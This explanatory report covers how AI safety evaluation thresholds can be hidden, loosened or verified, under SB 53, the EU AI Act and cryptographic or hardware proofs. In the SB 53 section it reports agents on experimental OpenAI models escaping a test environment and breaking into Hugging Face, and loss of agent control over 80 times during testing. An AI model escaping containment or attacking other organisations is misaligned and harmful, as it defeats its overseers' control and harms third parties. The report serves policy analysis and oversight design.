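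They consider a ban on payment for favourable results insufficient, because an auditor may still hope for more work. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they called for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. For example, a common fund could pay the auditors while an independent body assigned them to companies. The industry would still pay the fees, but an auditor could no longer lose a client by criticising it.

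Financial auditors also work from established accounting rules, and AI auditors have no equivalent. Even with those rules, some financial auditors have missed or tolerated fraud. An AI auditor judging whether a secret threshold is reasonable has more discretion, and outsiders would find it harder to show that the auditor had used it badly.

Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner answers to the regulator, while METR's team is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

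### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a reliable verdict reduces risk only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do. It drew 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

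Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but took binding action in only one case.

The 86% of problems counted as having no response could include some that companies fixed quietly. The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. Companies have reason to keep fixes quiet, since describing one can show attackers where the weakness was.

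The figure is still a concern for anyone judging progress from outside, because a problem that a company fixed silently looks the same as one it ignored. Without publishing the technical details, a company could state which findings it had acted on and let the evaluator report whether it had tested the fixes, as METR and Redwood had not been able to do when they published their summary on OpenAI.

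## What the law lets developers withhold and what regulators can see

During 2026, some of the promises in developers' safety frameworks became enforceable. California's main AI safety law took effect on 1 January, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for the most capable models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the voluntary White House accord of September, these laws carry penalties. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish the threshold behind a safety verdict, but they differ mainly in whether a regulator gets to see it.

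### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers" (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

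Such a company must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

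The act does not require a numerical threshold, and a company has a lot of freedom in describing its "approach". It could probably comply by stating a threshold in one sentence and explaining that a committee decides, from tests and expert opinion, whether a model has reached it.

When the company deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Since the company only has to summarise the results, it may be enough to report a result as "below threshold".

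The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

### What a developer may redact

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. Anthropic's own policy lists similar grounds. A developer could plausibly use at least two of these grounds to withhold an evaluation threshold, by arguing that the number would reveal its testing methods to rivals and the weak points of its safeguards to attackers.

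The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If the reason for a redaction is sensitive, the description can be very general. The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary, and no official has to approve them.

A developer that redacts a published document must also keep the unredacted text for five years. If it redacts a cut-off in March 2027, an investigator in 2031 should still be able to compare the full text with what the developer announced at the time. But the duty covers only information removed from a published document. If a cut-off appears only in an internal test plan, this clause does not require the developer to keep it.

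SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted framework to anyone.

### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They partly fill the gap left by the definition of "deploy", but because a summary is selective, a company can leave out a cut-off without saying so.

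The Office must restrict access to staff who need the information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the full act, includes an exemption from the state's public-records law for the internal-use assessments, reports of serious incidents and employees' complaints, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. The Office and the Attorney General may share incident reports and employees' complaints with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The provision that allows this sharing does not mention the internal-use summaries.

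From 2027 the Office will also publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The act does not provide for a similar report on the internal-use summaries, so it gives the public no way to tell whether developers' own assessments are getting better or worse.

Employees can also bring information to the state. A developer may not punish a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A member of the testing team would probably qualify, but a software engineer who happened to see a changed cut-off in a shared document would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created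 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing the group of covered employees.

### Penalties and false statements

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or violates its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

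The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, or about whether the company follows its framework. The AGORA text excuses a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This excuse doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, so a company that honestly misread its own promise could still be liable, although the court would consider the severity of the violation when setting the penalty.

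### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the same companies differently. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it doesn't specify what a threshold should look like.

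That detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished drafting in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, or they have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined.

Signatories must set risk acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough to proceed. For each systemic risk, they normally define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also allow a safety margin for errors in their assessment and for safeguards that work less well than expected. A threshold that refers to "meaningful assistance" with no way to measure it would be hard to reconcile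 with these requirements.

Signatories give two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They submit their unredacted framework, and each update to it, within five business days of confirming it. They normally also submit a model report by the time they place a model on the EU market. In that report, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margin they used and what would invalidate their reasoning. They may redact from it only what national security law requires.

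The public is entitled to see much less than regulators. Signatories publish summaries of both documents "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. An EU official could therefore know that a company's safety margin had halved but be unable to tell the public.

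Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, stating what it needs, why, and by when. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which could delay checks on some of the older models that new ones are compared with.

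Fines for breaching the Act's duties, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California would have to prove several hundred separate violations to reach a similar sum under SB 53.

| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
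|---|---|---|
| Published | The framework; a summary of risk assessments and results at each deployment | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Sent only to the authority | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Grounds for removing text from public versions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
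| Who sees the unredacted text | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office, with a narrow exception for national security law |
| False statements | Up to $1 million per violation, if the Attorney General sues | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading answers to a formal request |

### New York, Illinois and California's new audit laws

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, resembles California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. As of December 2026 the law is not yet in force, so nobody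 knows how closely that office will look at redactions.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. The annual audits begin in 2028. How useful they are when thresholds are unpublished will depend on whether the auditor can read the unredacted criteria and compare them from year to year.

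California's SB 53 leaves out the mandatory audits that were in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audit provisions could return under the next governor.

In September 2026 California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a state-recognised framework for AI auditing that includes independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws. State recognition may help readers identify competent auditors, but it does not by itself give any auditor access to a developer's evaluation threshold.

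Congress could pass a law that overrides all of these state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### A looser cut-off, redacted in both versions

Suppose a developer is subject to all these laws and has signed the EU Code. Its framework sets a cut-off of 50% on a test of biological skills, and the developer redacts the number in the public version. A new model scores 55%. On Monday 1 March 2027 the developer raises the cut-off to 60%, and on 10 March it releases the model worldwide as "below threshold". It redacts the new number too.

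| Who | When | What they learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | By 8 March | Both numbers and the company's reasons for the change | Ask questions, test the model, require changes or a recall |
| The public | 10 March | The model is "below threshold" | Very little |
| The public | By 31 March | The framework has changed, with a justification that may be partly redacted | Question the company or complain to the Attorney General |
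| California's Attorney General | After a complaint or a tip | Both numbers, if the company hands over the full text | Sue |
| An auditor in Illinois | 2028 | Both numbers, if the audit covers them | Report on the change |

The AI Office is the only outside body sure to learn of the change before the release, and it has two days to react. The developer can release the model without the Office's approval, so any objection will probably come when people are already using it. If the developer had not signed the Code, the Office might not learn of the change until it asked.

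In California, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In this case, the deadline falls three weeks after the release. Readers would then see a new version with the same passage redacted as in the old one. A careful company might explain that it had "recalibrated" a biological test without saying whether it had made the test stricter or more lenient.

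It is unclear whether the release on 10 March would break the law, and no court has decided such a case. On that day the published framework still contained a redacted cut-off that the model had exceeded. But a developer has 30 days to publish a modification after making it, so the new cut-off probably applies from 1 March. The Attorney General would have a better case that "below threshold" was misleading, because the company knew that the same result would have been a failure ten days earlier. The company would reply that it had good scientific reasons for the change and that its statement was literally true.

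Whether the developer must disclose the change also depends on where it wrote the number down. If the framework says only that the company uses "appropriate quantitative tests", and the 50% appears in a separate test protocol, the company can argue that it has not modified its framework and publish nothing on 31 March. The change could then stay secret unless an employee reported it or the state asked about the cut-off. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated SB 53 or created a specific and substantial danger, and SB 53 doesn't prohibit loosening a cut-off.

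New York's new office would start from the same published documents, but it is more likely than an emergency-services agency to compare the two versions and ask what changed, because its job is to assess large developers. The Illinois auditor would arrive more than nine months after the release.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the meaning of a published commitment. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after the law took effect. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated state law by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards in its framework.

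OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the new model's safety report.

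OpenAI also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, given that a less advanced predecessor had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. So even on OpenAI's reading, the verdict depended on a second threshold, for autonomy, that was not clear to outsiders.

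If OpenAI's clarification changed the framework, SB 53 required the company to publish the modified version and justify it within 30 days, but it had no such duty if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. Companies will therefore prefer to call their edits clarifications. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the original documents unambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that either way OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release.

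The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it does not appear to have announced an outcome by December 2026. The office may have reviewed the complaint and found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have opened a case, so its silence is not evidence for either side. Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties, so the Midas Project cannot get a ruling on them by itself.

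OpenAI's reading would have been easier to accept if it had published it before it had a model that depended on it.

### What the state could learn about the Hugging Face attack

In a more serious event in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident.

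Most categories of "critical safety incident" in the act require death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July agents arguably came close to this, but the wording leaves plenty of room to disagree. A reporting threshold can be public and still be so high that developers don't have to report an event the authorities would want to know about.

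Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to also require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

Attorney General Rob Bonta used his general powers instead. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena, served around the end of September, for information about this and other cybersecurity incidents. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI had told his office that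 it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), a company spokesperson says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Still, if Bonta's account of the subpoenas is accurate, officials may not get a document even when they have the right to demand it. An official seeking a redacted cut-off might at first receive the redacted version again, and would then have to ask a court to compel the company to produce the rest.

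The lawsuit's two claims rest on older and broader laws than SB 53, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies. He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below the maximum under SB 53. He also wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, two remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not offer.

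Private groups can try the same route. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the alleged conduct, which may be difficult here. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could request internal documents and might get to read material the companies have redacted, although courts often order the parties to keep such material confidential.

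### Whether vague thresholds are safer for developers

A law that makes companies keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Two developers might have models that both score 52% on the same dangerous-skills test. One has promised to add safeguards at 50%, and the other has promised to add them when its safety committee concludes that a model gives "meaningful" help to attackers. If both release without new safeguards, the first has plainly broken its framework and could owe a penalty, while the second has probably complied, as long as its committee discussed the matter and reached a defensible conclusion.

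Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI's main defence was that its own wording was unclear. If that defence succeeds, lawyers at other developers may be reluctant to approve a framework with exact numbers.

The evidence that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer is mixed. Anthropic replaced its if-then commitments with a looser policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. But it gave reasons other than the law, and it has since made its threshold for automated research more precise. OpenAI had adopted "holistic judgment" in April 2025, before SB 53 passed. Vagueness has causes other than this law, including scientific uncertainty about what the tests show.

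The size of the penalty matters too. If a three-month delay would cost a developer $300 million in sales, the risk of a $1 million fine will hardly affect how its lawyers draft the framework. A public finding that it broke a safety promise would probably hurt it more than the fine. Larger fines would give developers that have made exact promises more reason to keep them, but would also give all developers more reason to avoid making such promises. Larger fines therefore work better alongside a rule about how specific a framework has to be.

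A company can also keep its legal framework separate from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. There are sensible reasons for this, since a legal document has to follow the statute's list of topics. But an outsider who finds that a company has broken a promise then has to check which document contained it, because a promise in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable as part of the legal framework. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply to such a promise.

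The EU Code deals with vagueness more directly by asking for measurable tiers. But it largely lets developers choose the tiers, so a company can meet the requirement with a precise number that is too lenient. Someone who reads only that company's framework might not notice. The AI Office holds the unredacted frameworks of several signatories, so it can compare them and ask why one company's tier for the same risk is so much higher than the others'.

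## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about hidden thresholds

When the developer in the redaction example raised its cut-off from 50% to 60%, the public saw the same redacted passage and could not tell that anything had changed. Three tools could let an honest developer prove at least part of what it claims about the cut-off without publishing the number. A cryptographic commitment fixes a hidden value in advance. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran while keeping the data secret.

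| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The cut-off, a random number, the date | A short code, published before the test | The cut-off revealed later is the original one | Whether the score is genuine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model's weights, the test, the cut-off | A file that outsiders can check | This model scored below this cut-off on this test | Whether the test and the cut-off are any good |
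| Trusted execution environment | The same, in encrypted form | A result signed by the processor | The same, if the hardware is sound | The same, and whether someone has broken the hardware |

### Fixing the cut-off before the test

To make a commitment, a developer uses a one-way hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file or to find two files with the same code. If H is the function, the developer publishes the following code before the test and keeps the three inputs private:

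H(cut-off, random number, date)

Suppose the developer commits to a cut-off of 50% on 1 February 2027, but by 1 March its model has scored 55% and it wishes it had chosen 60%. An auditor later checks the verdict by asking the developer for the three inputs and hashing them. The result matches the published code only if the developer gives the original 50%, which shows the auditor that the model failed. The developer can still raise its cut-off openly by publishing a second commitment, but then everyone can see that there are two and ask why.

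The random number is necessary because a whole-number percentage has only 101 possible values. Without it, anyone who knew the date could hash all 101 and see which one matched. Keeping the date secret would hardly help, since a year of dates gives only 36,865 combinations, which a laptop can try in less than a second. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, which would take about 10^19 years to try at a trillion guesses per second.

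A dishonest developer could publish commitments to 40%, 50% and 60% in obscure places and, after a score of 55%, reveal only the commitment to 60%. It could also commit to cut-offs for five tests and never mention the ones that the model failed. Neither trick works if the developer must put all its commitments in a public log that it cannot edit, with one entry for each test of each model, and open every entry to an auditor by a set date. If it refuses to open an entry, outsiders should treat that test as failed.

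The log also establishes the timing. A developer can include any date in the hash, so the date is evidence only if someone else recorded when the hash appeared. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposed a similar record-keeping system for governments that follow secret rules about access to encrypted data. Auditors could check the secret records against the secret rules, and nobody could back-date an entry. The proposal uses a public blockchain, but a simpler log that outsiders regularly copy would probably be enough for evaluation thresholds.

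A commitment cannot prove that the developer chose the threshold without knowing roughly how the model would score. Developers can test unfinished versions of a model during training. A developer that has privately scored one of these versions at 52% can commit to a threshold of 60% with a rough idea of the final score. It would know less about the likely score if it had to commit before training began.

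Google DeepMind and OpenAI leave room for expert judgement in their verdicts, so they may have no numerical threshold to hash. They could instead publish a hash of the document that sets out the tests, the scoring method and the questions for the experts. An auditor could then check whether the company had followed its plan, but not whether the experts had judged well.

### Proving a verdict without revealing the model

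Checking an ordinary commitment requires seeing the inputs, but a zero-knowledge proof can be checked without revealing them to anyone outside the company. A developer could prove that its commitments for two successive models contain the same cut-off, or that the newer one is lower, and the public would know that the cut-off had not been loosened. If the developer had also committed to the scores, it could prove that the safety margin was between 10 and 20 points. These proofs are fast because they involve only a few numbers. However, they do not show whether the scores the developer committed to are true.

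To rule out a false score, the developer has to prove that the score came from running the model. It publishes commitments to the weights W, the test T and the cut-off c. It then proves that it knows values of W, T and c that match the commitments and for which the model with weights W scores less than c on T.

The checker can verify this without repeating the whole computation, because a few random checks are very likely to expose a false result. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. If A, B and C each have n rows and n columns, checking that A × B = C by redoing the multiplication takes about n³ steps. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that the checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) = C × r, which takes about 3n² steps. For n = 5,000, that is 75 million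 steps instead of 125 billion. If the checker does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p.

Modern proof systems apply the same principle of random checking to the rest of the model's computation, and the zero-knowledge versions also mask the numbers the checker sees. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose prime is about 2.1 billion. Its checks use a much larger set of numbers built from that prime, and Solberg puts the chance of accepting a false claim at about 1 in 2^103 under stated assumptions.

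Researchers proposed proofs about hidden decision rules before today's language models existed. In *Accountable algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues wanted automated decisions to meet legal and social standards even when the public could not see the whole system. Their earlier summary of the same name (2016) defines "procedural regularity" as the property that decisions follow "a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases". According to the abstract of a talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can produce public logs that guarantee all decisions followed the same policy. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a guarantee that they had applied the same threshold to every model.

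*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could prove that a model with private weights had reached a stated level of performance or fairness on public test inputs. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can send in a single message. To cover a secret test with a secret cut-off, the developer would have to commit to the test and the cut-off as well as the weights.

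The main obstacle was the size of the models. Some of the paper's co-authors worked at EZKL, which makes a toolkit for such proofs. When *NanoZK* (2026) tested this toolkit on parts of a language model, the toolkit ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine at a width of 512. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text, and large models have widths of several thousand.

### What the proofs cost in 2025 and 2026

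Proof systems have improved very quickly. The table gives their proving times. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024. Qu, Sun and colleagues presented their system in *zkGPT* (2025), and its time comes from Solberg. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve. The VerInf time comes from Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.

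| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | One run of the model | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 CPU threads |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches |
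| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

The times are not directly comparable because the hardware differs and some systems prove more than others. But VerInf and FlashProve ran the same model, and FlashProve was more than 5,000 times faster per token.

Anthropic published FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at two universities and the cryptography company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor (GPU). Producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Before the first proof, the developer must commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB, and checking it takes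 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its version of the model, and the computing for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Solberg acknowledges that Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so in its current form Sable suits open models better than secret ones.

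FlashProve would be fast enough for a developer to prove its results on a multiple-choice test. For 200 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, it would need about 31 minutes on one GPU after the initial commitment. The proofs would total about 3.8 GB, and an auditor could check them in just under an hour.

FlashProve would prove only part of the verdict: that a committed model produced a particular reply. The checker has to know both the question and the reply. An auditor who held the secret test could check the replies, mark them, open the commitment to the cut-off and announce the verdict without seeing the weights. For the public to check the verdict directly, the developer would need a further proof that covered the marking and hid the questions and replies. Such a proof could cover the marking of multiple-choice answers, which is simple arithmetic, but if human experts grade long answers,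 no proof can cover how they reached their grades.

### Gaps between the proof and a real test

FlashProve and Sable prove the behaviour of a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can vary with the hardware and how the software groups calculations. The two versions may give different replies. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from a conventional version of the model matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position.

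Models that give different replies can still get similar scores. Solberg found that Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A difference that small hardly matters if a model is 20 points below the cut-off, but it could change the result for a model that is one point below.

How a system treats unfinished replies matters more in a dangerous-capability test because the developer benefits from a low score. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. A developer could stop the model just before it gave a correct answer, and the proof would still pass. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have. An auditor using FlashProve would have to insist on complete replies.

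FlashProve also assumes that the model always chooses its highest-scoring token. Under that rule, repeating a task gives the same answer, so the tester gains nothing from it. A looser mode allows other tokens but does not check that the developer picked them at random as promised. Sable can prove that tokens were chosen at random, using a seed that the developer did not select.

Both systems are also limited in how much text they can handle. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384, which took 398 seconds. A cyber exercise in which a model runs commands for hours can involve far more tokens. For now, these proofs suit short question-and-answer tests better than the long tasks that developers increasingly rely on.

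The software could also contain mistakes. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol rejects false claims. However, Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program people would use all match. According to Ticong, Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research prototype and has not announced plans to use it in its products.

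### Running the test inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment requires much less computation, but users have to trust the hardware. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that is supposed to be impossible to extract. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a published program. This check is called remote attestation.

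Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around it for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other:

1. If the model is too large for the protected hardware, the developer loads it into a TEE that compresses it. The TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the compressed model to the hash of the original.
2. For the audit, a fresh TEE starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test and scoring code.
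3. The TEE decrypts everything internally, runs the test and produces a single score. It signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test and the code, and the statement goes into a public log.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE loads the model and refuses to continue if its hash is not the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

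The developer never sees the test questions and the auditor never sees the weights, although a developer that can repeat the audit many times may learn about the test from the scores. To keep the score secret too, the auditor could put the threshold in the scoring code and have the code output only a pass or fail verdict, or a range for how far the score was from the threshold.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of this hardware. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The protected version produced 1.84 tokens per second on a CPU, compared with 202 for an unprotected, uncompressed version on a GPU. At those speeds, a 200,000-token test would take about 30 hours on the protected version and about 17 minutes on the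 other.

Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their price table gives a higher figure. The protected run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU run $0.12, so the protected run was about 48 times as expensive. The 21.7 figure fits the $2.61 cost of an unprotected CPU run. The protection therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from using a CPU. They expect an overhead of as little as five times with GPUs that support this protection, but noted that such hardware could not at the time protect a model spread over several GPUs, as the largest models are.

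Compressing the model may be a bigger problem than the cost. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original. In the earlier example of three successive models, the last one was only 6 points below the cut-off, so a 7.5-point loss from compression could explain why it fell below. The signed statement in step 1 proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that it is equally capable.

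OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, had used TEEs in an AI evaluation in 2023, though Schnabl and colleagues considered its method less general and harder to reproduce. Much of the hardware for a protected evaluation may arrive anyway, because developers have commercial reasons to adopt it. Anthropic announced in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* that it has worked on this hardware to protect model weights and user data. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, modern CPUs and some AI chips already support remote attestation.

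### Weaknesses of protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection in TEEs. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as patterns in encrypted memory. Other attacks interrupt the processor at chosen moments or make it read the wrong part of its memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws. The attestation identifies the software that the processor loaded, so a checker can reject a version with a known flaw.

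An auditor has to worry about tampering by the developer, which has a reason to alter the result and may own the machine, giving it physical access. This is unusual, since a bank that rents protected hardware from a cloud company mainly worries about outsiders. Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on a cloud provider's machines, which reduces the risk of tampering by the developer, but both sides then have to trust that provider, because it also makes the protected hardware.

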